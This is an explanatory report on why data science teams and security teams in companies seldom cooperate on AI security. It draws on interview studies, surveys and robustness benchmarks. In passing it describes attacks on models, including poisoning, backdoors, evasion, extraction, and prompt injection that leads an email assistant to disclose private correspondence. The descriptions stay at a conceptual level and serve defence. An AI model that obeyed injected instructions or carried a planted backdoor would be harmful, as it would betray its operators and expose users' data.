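# Why data science teams resist AI security, and how outside guidance can build cooperation

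## Data science teams, security teams and the attacks on AI systems

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and the software around them from deliberate attack. In companies that build or adapt their own AI models, this work falls to two teams. The data science team prepares data and builds, trains and maintains machine learning models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples. The security team, usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects the organisation's systems and data from attack. The two teams often have little contact, even though the data scientists understand the model and the security team understands attackers' methods. Many models go into use without anyone checking them for weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

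The reasons data science and security teams fail to cooperate, and how much outside guidance can change, depend partly on each team's daily work. Outside guidance here means security advice, codes and standards from a body outside the organisation.

### An ordinary project

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags suspicious card payments. Its staff would probably go through the four stages described in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which are based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022.

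Work begins with data preparation. Data engineers build and run the pipelines that collect and clean the payment records, usually on a fixed schedule. People have to label past payments as honest or fraudulent, but they often can't know which is correct until later. One engineer at a finance company told Shankar and colleagues that feedback always lagged by at least two weeks. During experimentation, data scientists study the records and suggest signals that might indicate fraud, such as two purchases in distant cities within an hour. Machine learning engineers, who combine data skills with software engineering, test these ideas and keep the ones that improve the results. During evaluation and deployment, they release the new model to a small share of customers and then to larger shares, and a person approves each step. Monitoring and response continue for as long as the model is in use.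 Engineers take turns on call, look into alerts and retrain the model on fresh data. Among the interviewees, the time between retrainings ranged from an hour to a few months. Data engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers make up the data science team.

Managers judge this team by the working models it produces. During experiments, the main measure is a statistical score such as accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. Speed also matters, and a manager at an autonomous vehicle company told Shankar and colleagues that the number one performance indicator was the "rate of experimentation". Before a first release, mature teams also agree with product managers or customers on a commercial measure, such as how many users click or how many leave. The bank might count the fraud losses it avoided and the honest customers it wrongly blocked. A model can do well on all of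 these measures and still be easy to attack, because the scores describe its behaviour on ordinary cases.

Some of the team's checks come close to a security test. At one financial technology company, staff could pose as customers and insult a chatbot to see whether it swore back. The study is good evidence of the team's duties, but none of its six groups of interview questions concerned security, so it is poor evidence of what team members think about attackers. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) summarizes earlier interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 practitioners as showing that functionality had priority and security was peripheral.

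The security team, by contrast, is responsible for protecting systems from attack. Its staff control who can reach which system, search for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, watch for intrusions and lead the response when one succeeds. They often start from a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what result. When they do well, attacks do no harm, so managers have little to measure. In a survey by ISACA (2025), a professional association for people in security, audit and related fields, 55% of cybersecurity teams were short of staff.

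Security staff might well be involved in the bank's project only twice, when the data scientists ask for access to payment records and when someone wants approval for the servers shortly before launch. Surveys suggest that companies now involve them more often than they used to. According to ISACA's *Nearly Half of Companies Exclude Cybersecurity Teams* (2024), 45% of security professionals or teams had no part in developing, onboarding or implementing AI. A year later, 40% of respondents told ISACA that they had taken part in implementation, up from 29%. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so once. About a third of organisations had no process.

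These figures need careful reading because "AI tools" can include software a company merely buys, and a review may cover passwords and data leaks but not the weaknesses of the model itself. Direct tests of the model looked much rarer in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 21 practitioners. Only one member of this varied but not representative group reported having tested a model for such weaknesses in advance. Readiness after launch is also doubtful. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 3,400 professionals, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

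How to divide responsibility between the teams is still open to debate. In TechTarget's *Data governance for AI requires a cross-functional approach*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella proposes that security teams own threat modelling and defence against attacks on models, that AI teams own model performance, and that deployment require both teams. He offers this as a starting point for companies, arguing that no single group can see the whole risk.

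### What learning from data changes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A security flaw is typically in the code or its settings, and once someone finds it, the programmer can fix it and release a patch. A machine learning model has no such written rules. Instead, training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's answers fit the examples. Those numbers then determine how the model treats new cases, so anyone who can influence the examples can influence its behaviour without changing the code. Researchers use the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds, and for the defences against them.

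An attack can happen at one stage and cause harm at another. Mink and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. The attacker tampers with the data during collection, and defenders have to deal with it then or during model development, but the harm appears only once the model is in use. At the bank, the data engineers would see plausible payment records and the data scientists would see a good accuracy score. The security team might find no sign of a break-in, since the attacker may not have needed one. Months later, the model would fail to flag certain fraudulent payments. No single team sees the whole attack, so poor communication between them is itself a weakness.

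Repair is harder as well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts machine learning with modern cryptography, where specialists can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use. Companies adopt many of the defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Some defences are mathematically guaranteed to withstand a limited amount of tampering, but Mink and colleagues note that these often lower accuracy or require a larger model. Both effects worsen the measures by which managers judge the data science team.

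AI systems still need ordinary security. They run on servers, and an attacker who steals an administrator's password does not need a more sophisticated attack.

### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection

Evasion attacks happen once the model is in use. The attacker alters an input, often so slightly that people don't notice, and the model gives a wrong answer. A familiar example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign, though a human driver still reads it correctly.

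Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or changes some of the examples the model learns from. For example, if a spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail, spammers who can influence enough of that mail can cause the filter to let junk through or block legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues trace the poisoning of spam filters back to 2008.

Extraction attacks target confidential information. The attacker questions the model and uses its answers to build a working copy of it or to recover facts about its training data. A competitor might copy a firm's price-estimation service this way. If a hospital has trained a model on the records of patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a certain person's record was among them also learns that person's diagnosis.

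Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, the models behind today's chatbots. These models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, although its operator never gave it. A user can type such text directly, or an outsider can leave it in a document or web page that the model will later process. For example, an AI office assistant that summarises e-mail might open a message containing such text and disclose private correspondence. The possible damage grows as companies connect models to internal databases and let them take actions such as browsing the web.

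The attacks differ in how much access they need. Data poisoning requires some influence over the training data. Evasion and extraction can work with query access alone, which means submitting inputs and seeing outputs as any customer does. Vassilev and colleagues regard attacks that need so little knowledge of the system as the most practical. If the bank sold its fraud model as a service to other firms, strong network defences would do little against a dishonest client.

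Attackers have used these methods outside the laboratory. Mink and colleagues list cases in which attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, so that it classed harmless files as malicious, and deceived the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate its users. Others fed messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it produced discriminatory posts. It is hard to tell from a handful of cases how common such attacks are, but Mink and colleagues suspect that they are underreported because they are hard to detect.

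### Advice, standards, supervision and law

Many outside bodies publish guidance on these attacks, and some of it is more binding than the rest. The important difference for a company is what happens if it ignores the guidance.

| Kind | Who issues it | What happens to an organisation that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A government agency or expert group | The issuer imposes no penalty. The organisation carries the risk of an attack, and has some explaining to do after one. |
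| Standard | A standards body | No legal penalty follows from the standard alone. The organisation cannot claim to conform, and may lose a certificate or a customer who insists on it. |
| Supervisor's expectations | An authority that oversees licensed firms, such as a banking supervisor | Examiners can criticise the firm and tell it to put matters right. Closer oversight or formal measures may follow. |
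| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with power to make rules | Authorities can impose fines or orders, and injured parties may be able to sue. |

Titles don't reliably show which category a document belongs to. Vassilev and colleagues say in a footnote that their document is voluntary and has no force of law, and that the word "guidance" should not be read in its legal sense. *Guidelines for secure AI system development* is also advice, even though the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in 2023 with agencies from sixteen other countries.

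Advice and standards can become binding later, for example if a large customer writes a standard into a contract or a legislature builds it into a law. Even then, the requirement may produce only formal compliance, meaning that a required document exists or a required step took place. Buy-in means that the people who must carry out a practice adopt it willingly, and a data scientist can complete a checklist without it.

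### What people mean by resistance

Suppose the bank's model goes live without anyone checking whether it can withstand attack. A frustrated security manager might conclude that the data scientists resisted. The word "resisted" covers at least four situations, which call for different remedies.

The data scientists may not have known that people can attack a model. One practitioner told Mink and colleagues that the interview was the first he had heard of security problems at that level. Or they may have known but thought security was someone else's job. "It's not my problem, actually," said another practitioner, who assigned it to the security programmer. In neither case are they refusing to do the work. Explaining the attacks may help those who don't know about them, but a manager has to make security part of someone's job.

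In other cases, data scientists understand the request and accept that it concerns them, but disagree with it because the threat seems remote or the defence's drawbacks seem too great. One analyst told Mink and colleagues that accuracy mattered too much to a bank for it to give any up, and that the security staff should adapt instead of the modellers. Such an objection may be correct, and a security team that mistakes it for ignorance will offer training when it should be giving reasons for its request.

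People can also get round a rule by keeping a project away from a review they know the company requires, or by using AI tools at work without the organisation's approval, known as shadow AI. The evidence for this is thin. Michael Isensee, a partner at the consultancy KPMG, speaks of projects that move forward without security leaders, "in the shadows", but he doesn't say how many there are, and KPMG sells advice on the subject. About a third of the organisations that the World Economic Forum surveyed had no process for checking AI tools before deployment, so their staff had no such check to avoid.

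## The view that data scientists lack knowledge and a clear responsibility

On one view, most of what security managers take for resistance comes from a lack of knowledge and clear responsibility. Some data scientists don't know about the attacks or can't judge whether their own model is exposed. Others know, but nobody has made defence their job or put them in touch with the security team.

The evidence comes mainly from interviews and surveys of people who build models. The samples are small, and several over-represent people who already had some interest in security.

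### How many people know about the attacks

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations considered the security of AI systems important to their business. Only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Three said they were securing their models, 22 said they were not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. The paper gives the number without suitable tools as 25 of 28 in its introduction and 22 of 25 in its findings, which is almost the same proportion.

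The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe. Twenty-two of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government, and ten of those were cybersecurity organisations. Organisations in these fields should know more about attacks than an ordinary company does, so knowledge elsewhere was probably even poorer.

The security staff also had gaps in their knowledge in 2020, so a data scientist who asked them for advice might not have learned much. Many analysts assumed that TensorFlow, PyTorch and similar free toolkits for building models were already secure against attack, perhaps because large companies publish them. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

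In *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) studied individuals rather than organisations. They surveyed 83 practitioners with an online questionnaire between July and October 2020. (*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* wrongly describes this work as interviews with 72 people.) The questionnaire listed four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and briefly explained each so that practitioners could recognise an attack even if they didn't know its name. Even so, 24% had never heard of any of them.

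The researchers scored each respondent's awareness by the attacks and defences they knew, from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware. The median was 0.39. Because the scale is relative to this group, the scores don't measure how much respondents knew in absolute terms. Awareness was most strongly linked to years of work with machine learning, with a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It had no detectable link to level of education or company size. People who designed their own models scored higher than those who only applied existing libraries. Only 30% had learned anything about the security of machine learning at university, while about three quarters had learned about it in practice.

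Nearly two thirds of the respondents called securing models important or very important, but this opinion was almost unrelated to what they knew. Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some people gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the introduction said the survey was about security and privacy. The sample probably also overrepresented interested people, because the researchers advertised in LinkedIn and Reddit groups, offered no payment, and got only 94 completed surveys from the 1,471 people who opened the link, including some from students whose answers they removed. The true share who knew nothing was therefore probably higher than 24%, but it would have to be much higher for complete ignorance to explain most undefended models.

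### Mistaking an attack on the model for a break-in

A person may have heard of an attack and still misunderstand how it works. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied how practitioners picture their own systems and the places where an attacker could strike. They interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 staff. Each participant drew the steps of a real project on a shared digital whiteboard, from data to prediction, and talked about possible threats. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how these might work in that project. Five of the 15 had not mentioned attacks on machine learning before the interviewers raised the subject.

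Many participants confused attacks on a model with ordinary intrusion. One thought an attacker would have to breach Google's cloud infrastructure to poison data, although poisoned data can arrive in users' uploads. Another said that membership inference, an extraction attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, would require a login to the company's computers, although an attacker only needs to be able to query the model. Someone who holds this belief may sincerely tell the security team that passwords and access controls have dealt with the problem.

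Participants in eight interviews described a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, such as having a person check the data or retraining the model on difficult cases, but did not think of it as a defence. They had often introduced it to improve the results. So a few of these companies may have been better protected than their staff realised, though Bieringer and colleagues did not test whether the measures worked.

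Of the 14 participants who completed the background questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Their own accounts of their security knowledge were a poor guide to what they understood. One participant reported no knowledge of the subject but correctly explained that someone could send a model 100,000 images, collect the results and use them to build a copy. This is a reason for caution with questionnaires like that of Boenisch and colleagues, which rely on people's own reports of what they know.

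The researchers also approached two multinational companies, but both declined after internal risk assessments, so the sample lacks large firms with established security departments. The paper also contains a dating error, since it places the interviews in 2019 but attributes their remote format to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had not yet begun.

### Why the knowledge does not reach data scientists

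The interview study by Mink and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how this ignorance arises. They recruited 21 participants through the freelancing website Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. Participants needed at least a year's experience developing models, or gathering data for them, in a company. The advertisement did not mention security, and the interviewers avoided the subject while discussing participants' backgrounds and projects, to see whether anyone would bring it up. Later they asked what participants knew about adversarial machine learning, and then gave everyone the same definition.

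Nearly half of the 21 participants had not known about it, and only one had ever implemented a defence. These proportions describe only those 21 people, because the researchers wanted to find out which obstacles exist, not how common they are. The participants were aged 23 to 37 and mostly male. Recruitment through Upwork may also have affected the findings on isolation, because freelancers have fewer chances than permanent employees to get to know a company's security staff.

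Mink and colleagues examined where data scientists might have learned about attacks. Three participants had encountered the subject at university. All three could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Online courses were an important source of machine learning knowledge for many participants, but nobody had come across attacks on models in one. Company security training covered only general matters such as passwords and phishing. Research papers cover the subject in depth, but one participant guessed that about one in ten practitioners could read them. Several people had heard of attacks only by chance, through podcasts or social media, and one of them remembered more about the hacking than about the modelling.

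Participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses and explain difficult papers, so a team in which nobody knows about attacks tends to stay that way. Only one participant, a data scientist at a defence contractor, had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning. Other companies held lunches where employees presented their work to other teams. When the interviewer asked an engineer whether anyone had ever given a talk on security there, the engineer quickly answered "No". No participant recalled members of the security team taking part in such events. The separation between the teams is one cause of the data scientists' ignorance about security, and a company could reduce it at little expense by inviting security staff to these lunches.

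### Models without attack tests or monitoring

Most participants in the study tested their models, but only one had looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. They calculated accuracy and similar scores, and some tried awkward inputs such as negative numbers, unfamiliar formats or complicated sentences. One data scientist offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. Such games may reveal a weakness by luck, but they are unlikely to find an input that an attacker has calculated to make the model fail. They do show that some data scientists are happy to look for faults in their own work. These people lacked a method for finding the faults that an attacker would use, so ignorance seems a better explanation than unwillingness.

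None of the 21 participants monitored a model for attacks once it was in use. Some tracked its accuracy, and one team compared its current data with data from a month before. These checks might reveal poisoning that lowered the model's overall performance, but they would probably miss evasion, since the attacker may need to change only a few inputs. Other participants waited for clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their models at all. Most of these teams would have had no reliable way to notice an attack.

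Some participants knew about the attacks but misjudged their own exposure. One engineer, whose company let clients query its models over the internet, thought an evasion attack required getting deep into the company's internal systems, although an outsider can develop one through queries alone. A manager in banking, whose clients also supplied inputs and received predictions, considered the security team the first line of defence and was not very concerned, even though a dishonest client would already have access to the model.

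Some participants still misunderstood what access an attacker needs and which protections would help near the end of the interview, even after they had heard a definition of adversarial machine learning and seen several examples. Mink and colleagues could correct these misunderstandings only through detailed discussion. A short awareness message from the security team might therefore leave data scientists convinced that the existing firewall protects them.

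### Work that nobody has assigned

Knowledge is of limited use if it isn't clear who should act on it. Participants in this study often knew little about neighboring teams' work. Some data scientists could not say how their data had been collected or whether anyone had secured it, and a data engineer knew little about what the models had to do. Several participants assumed that data from inside the company or from a client was safe, though they knew of no check. The banking manager had never worked on a project with the information security team and said the two groups lived in different "worlds".

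When the interviewers asked who was responsible for protecting models, one participant said no one was. Others named web developers, IT or security staff, or the company's owner. Only one participant reported a dedicated team. If companies had written the duty down, participants would probably have agreed more, or at least mentioned a document.

Some participants took responsibility without being told to. One removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do. Others said they followed whatever rules the company gave them. The lack of a rule is enough to explain why someone like this doesn't add a defence, and a manager might change that just by issuing a rule.

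Employees may also say that security is someone else's job because they don't want the duty, and an interviewer who hears this from one employee can't easily tell whether the duty really belongs to someone else. Mink and colleagues did not report interviews with the participants' managers or security teams, who might have described the arrangement differently. Kumar and colleagues spoke to both developers and security staff, but they mostly counted answers by organisation and did not compare what the developer and the security person in each organisation believed about their duties.

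### Whether a security background makes people worry

If data scientists ignore attacks because they have not learned about them, people with a background in security should be more concerned than people who know only machine learning. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad and colleagues looked for this pattern in an online survey of 12 professionals, recruited through posters at a conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. Concern about attacks was associated with education and work experience in security, but its association with education and work experience in machine learning was not statistically significant.

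That standard isn't very reliable with only 12 people. The researchers ran six tests, one for each combination of education or work experience with security, privacy or machine learning. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of finding a link at least that strong if none existed, and researchers commonly accept a link when the value is below 0.05. The two values for security were 0.017 and 0.035. Those for machine learning were 0.056, just above the threshold, and 0.101. If no links existed, six independent tests at this threshold would still find at least one about a quarter of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.008. Neither security result falls below that, and only one of the two privacy results does, with a value of 0.001. Ten of the 12 people had also worked with machine learning, which left only two for comparison.

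A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), gives the idea better support. Grosse and colleagues questioned 139 people, and according to Mink and colleagues, prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how concerned the practitioners were. But concern could instead lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about attacks have more reason to read about them.

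### Who answers for AI in 2026

Much of this evidence is old for such a young field. Kumar, Boenisch and Bieringer all gathered their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and most of the people Mink interviewed built models for forecasting, classification or similar tasks. Publicity about prompt injection may have made attacks more familiar since then. Newer figures on ownership come from a benchmark that the security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published in October 2026. Hinton (2026) reports most of them in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, and Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, adds one for mid-sized companies.

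In this table, "AI governance" means oversight of how a company uses AI. It usually covers legal and ethical questions as well as security.

| Annual revenue | CISOs who answered | Companies with a head of AI security | Executive who most often answers for AI governance | Companies where the CISO answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 44% (6% as a dedicated role, 38% combined with another job) | CISO, 26% | 26% |
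| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 9%, probably counting dedicated roles only | Chief information officer, 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 65% (18% dedicated, 47% combined) | Chief AI officer or head of AI, 22% | 7% |

Coker compares 65% for the largest companies with 6% for the smallest, but the 6% excludes everyone who combines the role with another job. Including them raises the share to 44%, so company size matters much less than the comparison implies. The 65% is also imprecise. Even if the 73 CISOs were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

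Between 15% and 19% of the CISOs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Among the largest companies, only 22% had the most common arrangement. Companies still have no usual way of deciding who is in charge, which agrees with what data scientists told interviewers a few years earlier. The new post of head of AI security is a real change, although Artico makes its money by filling executive posts and so has an interest in reporting demand for new ones.

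Only CISOs answered these questions, and they could report who holds a title without knowing what a data scientist on an ordinary project believes. In most of the largest companies that have a head of AI security, that person also has another leadership job. A data scientist may never have met this executive. A company whose organisation chart looks complete may still not have assigned anyone to test a particular model.

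Security chiefs appear to accept responsibility for AI security. TechTarget's *From security to trust* cites a survey of more than 400 CISOs by HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, in which 84% said they managed AI security. Only a third tested their AI by attacking it. Some data scientists told Mink and colleagues that security staff would look after their models. Most of the surveyed CISOs would agree that this was their responsibility, but many would not have tested the models this way.

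Dividing the work among teams makes this harder. Stephen Vintz, joint chief executive of the security company Tenable, said at a conference in 2026 that the data science team owns the models, another team the production pipeline, the product team the integration and the legal department compliance. Security staff, he said, come in "at the end of the line". ITPro's *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious* also gives his example of a large financial institution whose security team set up an internal AI assistant wrongly, exposing confidential documents to thousands of employees. Vintz did not name the institution and his company sells security products, but the case is a useful warning against assuming that a model is safe because security specialists are in charge of it.

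### What people do once they know

Awareness of the attacks was evidently not enough to make data scientists defend their models in the study by Mink and colleagues. Nearly half of the 21 participants had not known about adversarial machine learning, so at least 11 had, but only one of the 21 had ever implemented a defence. At least ten people therefore knew about the attacks and had never implemented a defence. Some of them misunderstood the attacks and some thought that the work belonged to others, which still fits the broader view that data scientists lack knowledge and a clear responsibility.

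During the interviews, one engineer called the subject important and talked about looking for courses on it, while another heard the same explanation and still considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Six of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed felt insecure about attacks on machine learning once they had to think about them, and three of those six had not mentioned the subject before. After the interviews, many participants asked about defences against particular attacks.

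This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train data scientists, but people can easily show interest in front of a researcher who cares about the subject. Neither team reported going back to see whether anyone had taken a course or tested a model. The organisations that Kumar and colleagues visited give a reason for doubt, since all 28 said AI security mattered to their business but 22 were not ready to assign anyone to protect models from attack.

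Kakkad and colleagues tried practical exercises with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, the students fed false data to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a product. Afterwards, more students than before rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But ten of the 15 specialised in information security, and nearly all had done security competitions before. An exercise that works for them might bore or confuse a data scientist who has never thought about attackers.

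The data scientist at the defence contractor is the closest example of someone working with both knowledge and a clear responsibility. This participant had expert colleagues and was the only one of the 21 to recall an assigned task that explicitly took attacks on models into account. Clients had often not asked for such protection, and the team had to convince data suppliers that the danger was real. This case supports the view that knowledge and clear duties make the difference. But the participant also said that the team saw attacks "all the time", which would give any data scientists a reason to take them seriously, and a single case can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

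People's reasons also do not always fall under one explanation. The analyst who insisted that a bank could not give up any accuracy for a defence also told Mink and colleagues, "I just follow the protocols", and left protecting models to the security and IT staff. A manager could settle whose work model security is by writing it into this analyst's job, but the two teams would still have to decide whether the bank should accept a less accurate model.

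## The view that the two teams are rewarded for different things

Suppose the bank teaches its data scientists about attacks on models and makes defending the fraud model part of their jobs. On the incentive view, they would still put the work off, because the burden falls on them and other people get the benefit.

In a hypothetical case, a defence makes the fraud model slightly less accurate, and the extra mistakes cost the bank $100,000 a year, but it prevents attacks that would cost an average of $300,000 a year. The bank comes out $200,000 ahead, but the data science team's results show only lower accuracy and a later release, because nobody can identify the attacks that were prevented. A data scientist can understand the defence, believe in the threat and still get a better review by leaving the defence out. Whether real attacks are common enough to justify such costs is a separate dispute.

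Security staff have the opposite incentive. They may be blamed for a successful attack, while sales lost to a delayed release rarely count against them. Help Net Security's *Why an “all gas, no brakes” approach for AI use won’t work* calls business and technology leaders "the gas" and security, legal and compliance staff "the brakes". It says security is hard to value because its ideal outcome is "the absence of an event". In its example, a CISO asks a hospital's senior doctors for controls against data breaches, and they are bemused because preventing breaches isn't one of the hospital's goals. The author expects the doctors to be more willing if the CISO presents the same controls as a way to avoid interruptions to patient care. This is sensible advice, but the example is hypothetical and the author mentions having customers, so it's weak evidence of how doctors or data scientists behave.

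### Time and specialist staff

Several of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of defending their models but expected other business goals to take priority. An engineer with 14 years' experience who worked on logistics predictions said that companies squeezed projects into such short periods that there was "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". A software engineer said that people also need time to understand a defence before they can build one, and that there was no time to read all the research papers. Ignorance may therefore persist partly because managers give data scientists no time to learn.

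Specialists could do the work faster, but the data scientist at the defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that adequate protection would take "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year. This is one person's estimate, from a field with unusually determined attackers. A firm that forecasts sales would probably need much less. Mink and colleagues suggest that a company without such a budget have someone on its security team learn more about machine learning, which would be enough for simpler measures such as removing sensitive records from the training data. Even this may be difficult, since more than half of the cybersecurity teams in ISACA's 2025 survey were short of staff.

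People do find time for security when a client insists on it. An engineer at a data science contractor had taken security courses only because big clients wanted to see the certificates. The courses did not cover attacks on models, so the clients got their certificates but the models were no safer from those attacks. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered them.

The defence contractor's team pressed for protection even when no client had asked for it, but it faced so many attacks that a weak model would soon have caused the team trouble. Since almost none of the participants had built a defence, their remarks about time and money are predictions that could be too high or too low.

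### Why a defended model can be less accurate

The analyst who rejected any loss of accuracy explained that the bank doesn't want to lose money. Mink and colleagues take this as an example of financial work in which lost accuracy means lost revenue. This is one data analyst's account, and no bank confirmed it. The paper also lists the analyst's field as macroeconomic prediction for government finance, so the bank may not have been an ordinary lender. The logistics engineer, by contrast, thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse.

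The best-studied defence that can lower accuracy is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the examples. Adversarial training first finds the small change to each example that would most increase the model's error, then adjusts the model to handle the altered example correctly. It repeats this search throughout training because each adjustment can create new weaknesses. The aim is to reduce the worst error a permitted change could cause, averaged over all the examples.

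Adversarial training can make the model worse at ordinary cases. Suppose the fraud model uses one strong signal, two purchases in distant cities within an hour, and dozens of weak ones, such as the time of day and the exact amount. Together, the weak signals catch many frauds that the strong one misses, but a criminal can easily change the time or the amount. Adversarial training changes these details to fool the model, so the model learns to rely on them less. It then makes more mistakes on ordinary payments, where no one is trying to fool it.

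Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who found the trade-off to be inherent. It also cites Pang and colleagues, who argue that accuracy and resistance to attack can be reconciled. *Robust Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to achieve both.

### How much accuracy adversarial training costs

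RobustBench is a public ranking of image models trained to withstand attack. The figures below are for one of its several image sets, which consists of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The newest entries date from 2024.

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
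| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top-ranked model, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Two networks combined, 2024 (ranked sixth) | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Madry and colleagues' model misclassified 12.9% of ordinary images, about two and a half times the undefended model's 5.2%. The top-ranked model from 2024 misclassified only 6.3%, but it was much larger than either of them, and its developers trained it on an extra 300 million synthetic images. It still got more than a quarter of the images wrong under attack. The sixth-ranked entry beat the undefended model on ordinary images, but anyone who uses it has to run two large networks. These newer models lose less accuracy than Madry and colleagues' did, but companies have to pay for more computing.

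The ranking tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, so developers could design a defence that works against this collection but not against other attacks. The paper *RobustBench* therefore invites outside researchers to test the models with attacks designed for each defence. Such attacks have already lowered the recorded scores of several leading models.

Bunzel makes a fairer comparison by matching defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On the ten-category photographs, under the same limit on the attacker, the defended models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the average loss was 8.5 points. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because all 30 models had an exact match and 29 of them used no additional training data. The results varied widely, though,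 and on ImageNet they ranged from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of 20.5 points.

Bunzel's largest average loss, 17.5 points on a set with 100 categories, is probably wrong. In the preprint, one leading model scores 75.13%, 20.21 points below its undefended counterpart. That would put the counterpart at 95.34%, the score Bunzel gives for it on the easier ten-category set. An undefended network of a related design reached only 80.75% on the 100 categories. Exact matches alone give an average loss of about 14 points, but there are only ten. For comparison, RobustBench's top-ranked model on the 100-category set scores 75.22% on ordinary images.

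Mink and colleagues include adversarial training among the defences that keep accuracy about the same or improve it. Bunzel's figures contradict this, so the data scientists who worried about accuracy had good reason to. They would still have had trouble estimating the loss for their own projects, because papers on defences usually don't give the accuracy of a comparable undefended model. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as a kind of insurance premium, while a loss of 10 could make a model unusable. All of these measurements come from photographs, and adversarial training might change the accuracy of a model that sorts payment records by a different amount.

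### Security measures that do not change the model

Access control limits who can open the data or change the model, and logging records what people do with them. Neither changes the model's calculations or, normally, its training data, so its accuracy stays the same. A data scientist therefore can't object to logging changes to the training data on the grounds that it reduces accuracy.

*How to Navigate the Stiff-Arm When Protecting Your Generative AI Initiatives*, an article from the AI security testing company NetSPI, advises security teams to start with measures of this kind, protecting passwords and other credentials, infrastructure and data. It suggests that 80% of their effort could go to this work. The figure is a rule of thumb with no data behind it, but the order makes sense for a security team that wants to gain data scientists' trust, because it starts with the requests that burden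 them least.

These measures can still take up the data scientists' time. At the bank, they might wait weeks for permission to use payment records, and if the security team withheld some of them, the model could lose accuracy after all. In TechRadar's *How to accelerate AI adoption without creating unnecessary security risk*, Jason Taylor of the software company Entrata describes a compromise that one company made when it introduced AI. Staff separated lower-risk operational data from sensitive information and gave teams easier access to the lower-risk data. The bank could do something similar and keep its strictest approvals for records that identify customers.

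But access control and logging do little against a dishonest client who has permission to use the model. Mink and colleagues recommend that companies use a tool outside the model to watch for suspicious patterns of queries, because this has little or no effect on accuracy. The tool may detect an attack without making the model harder to fool, and it creates a privacy risk if it stores what customers submit. Still, it would give managers some evidence of whether attacks are happening before they decide whether to accept a less accurate model.

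### Why prestige goes to model building

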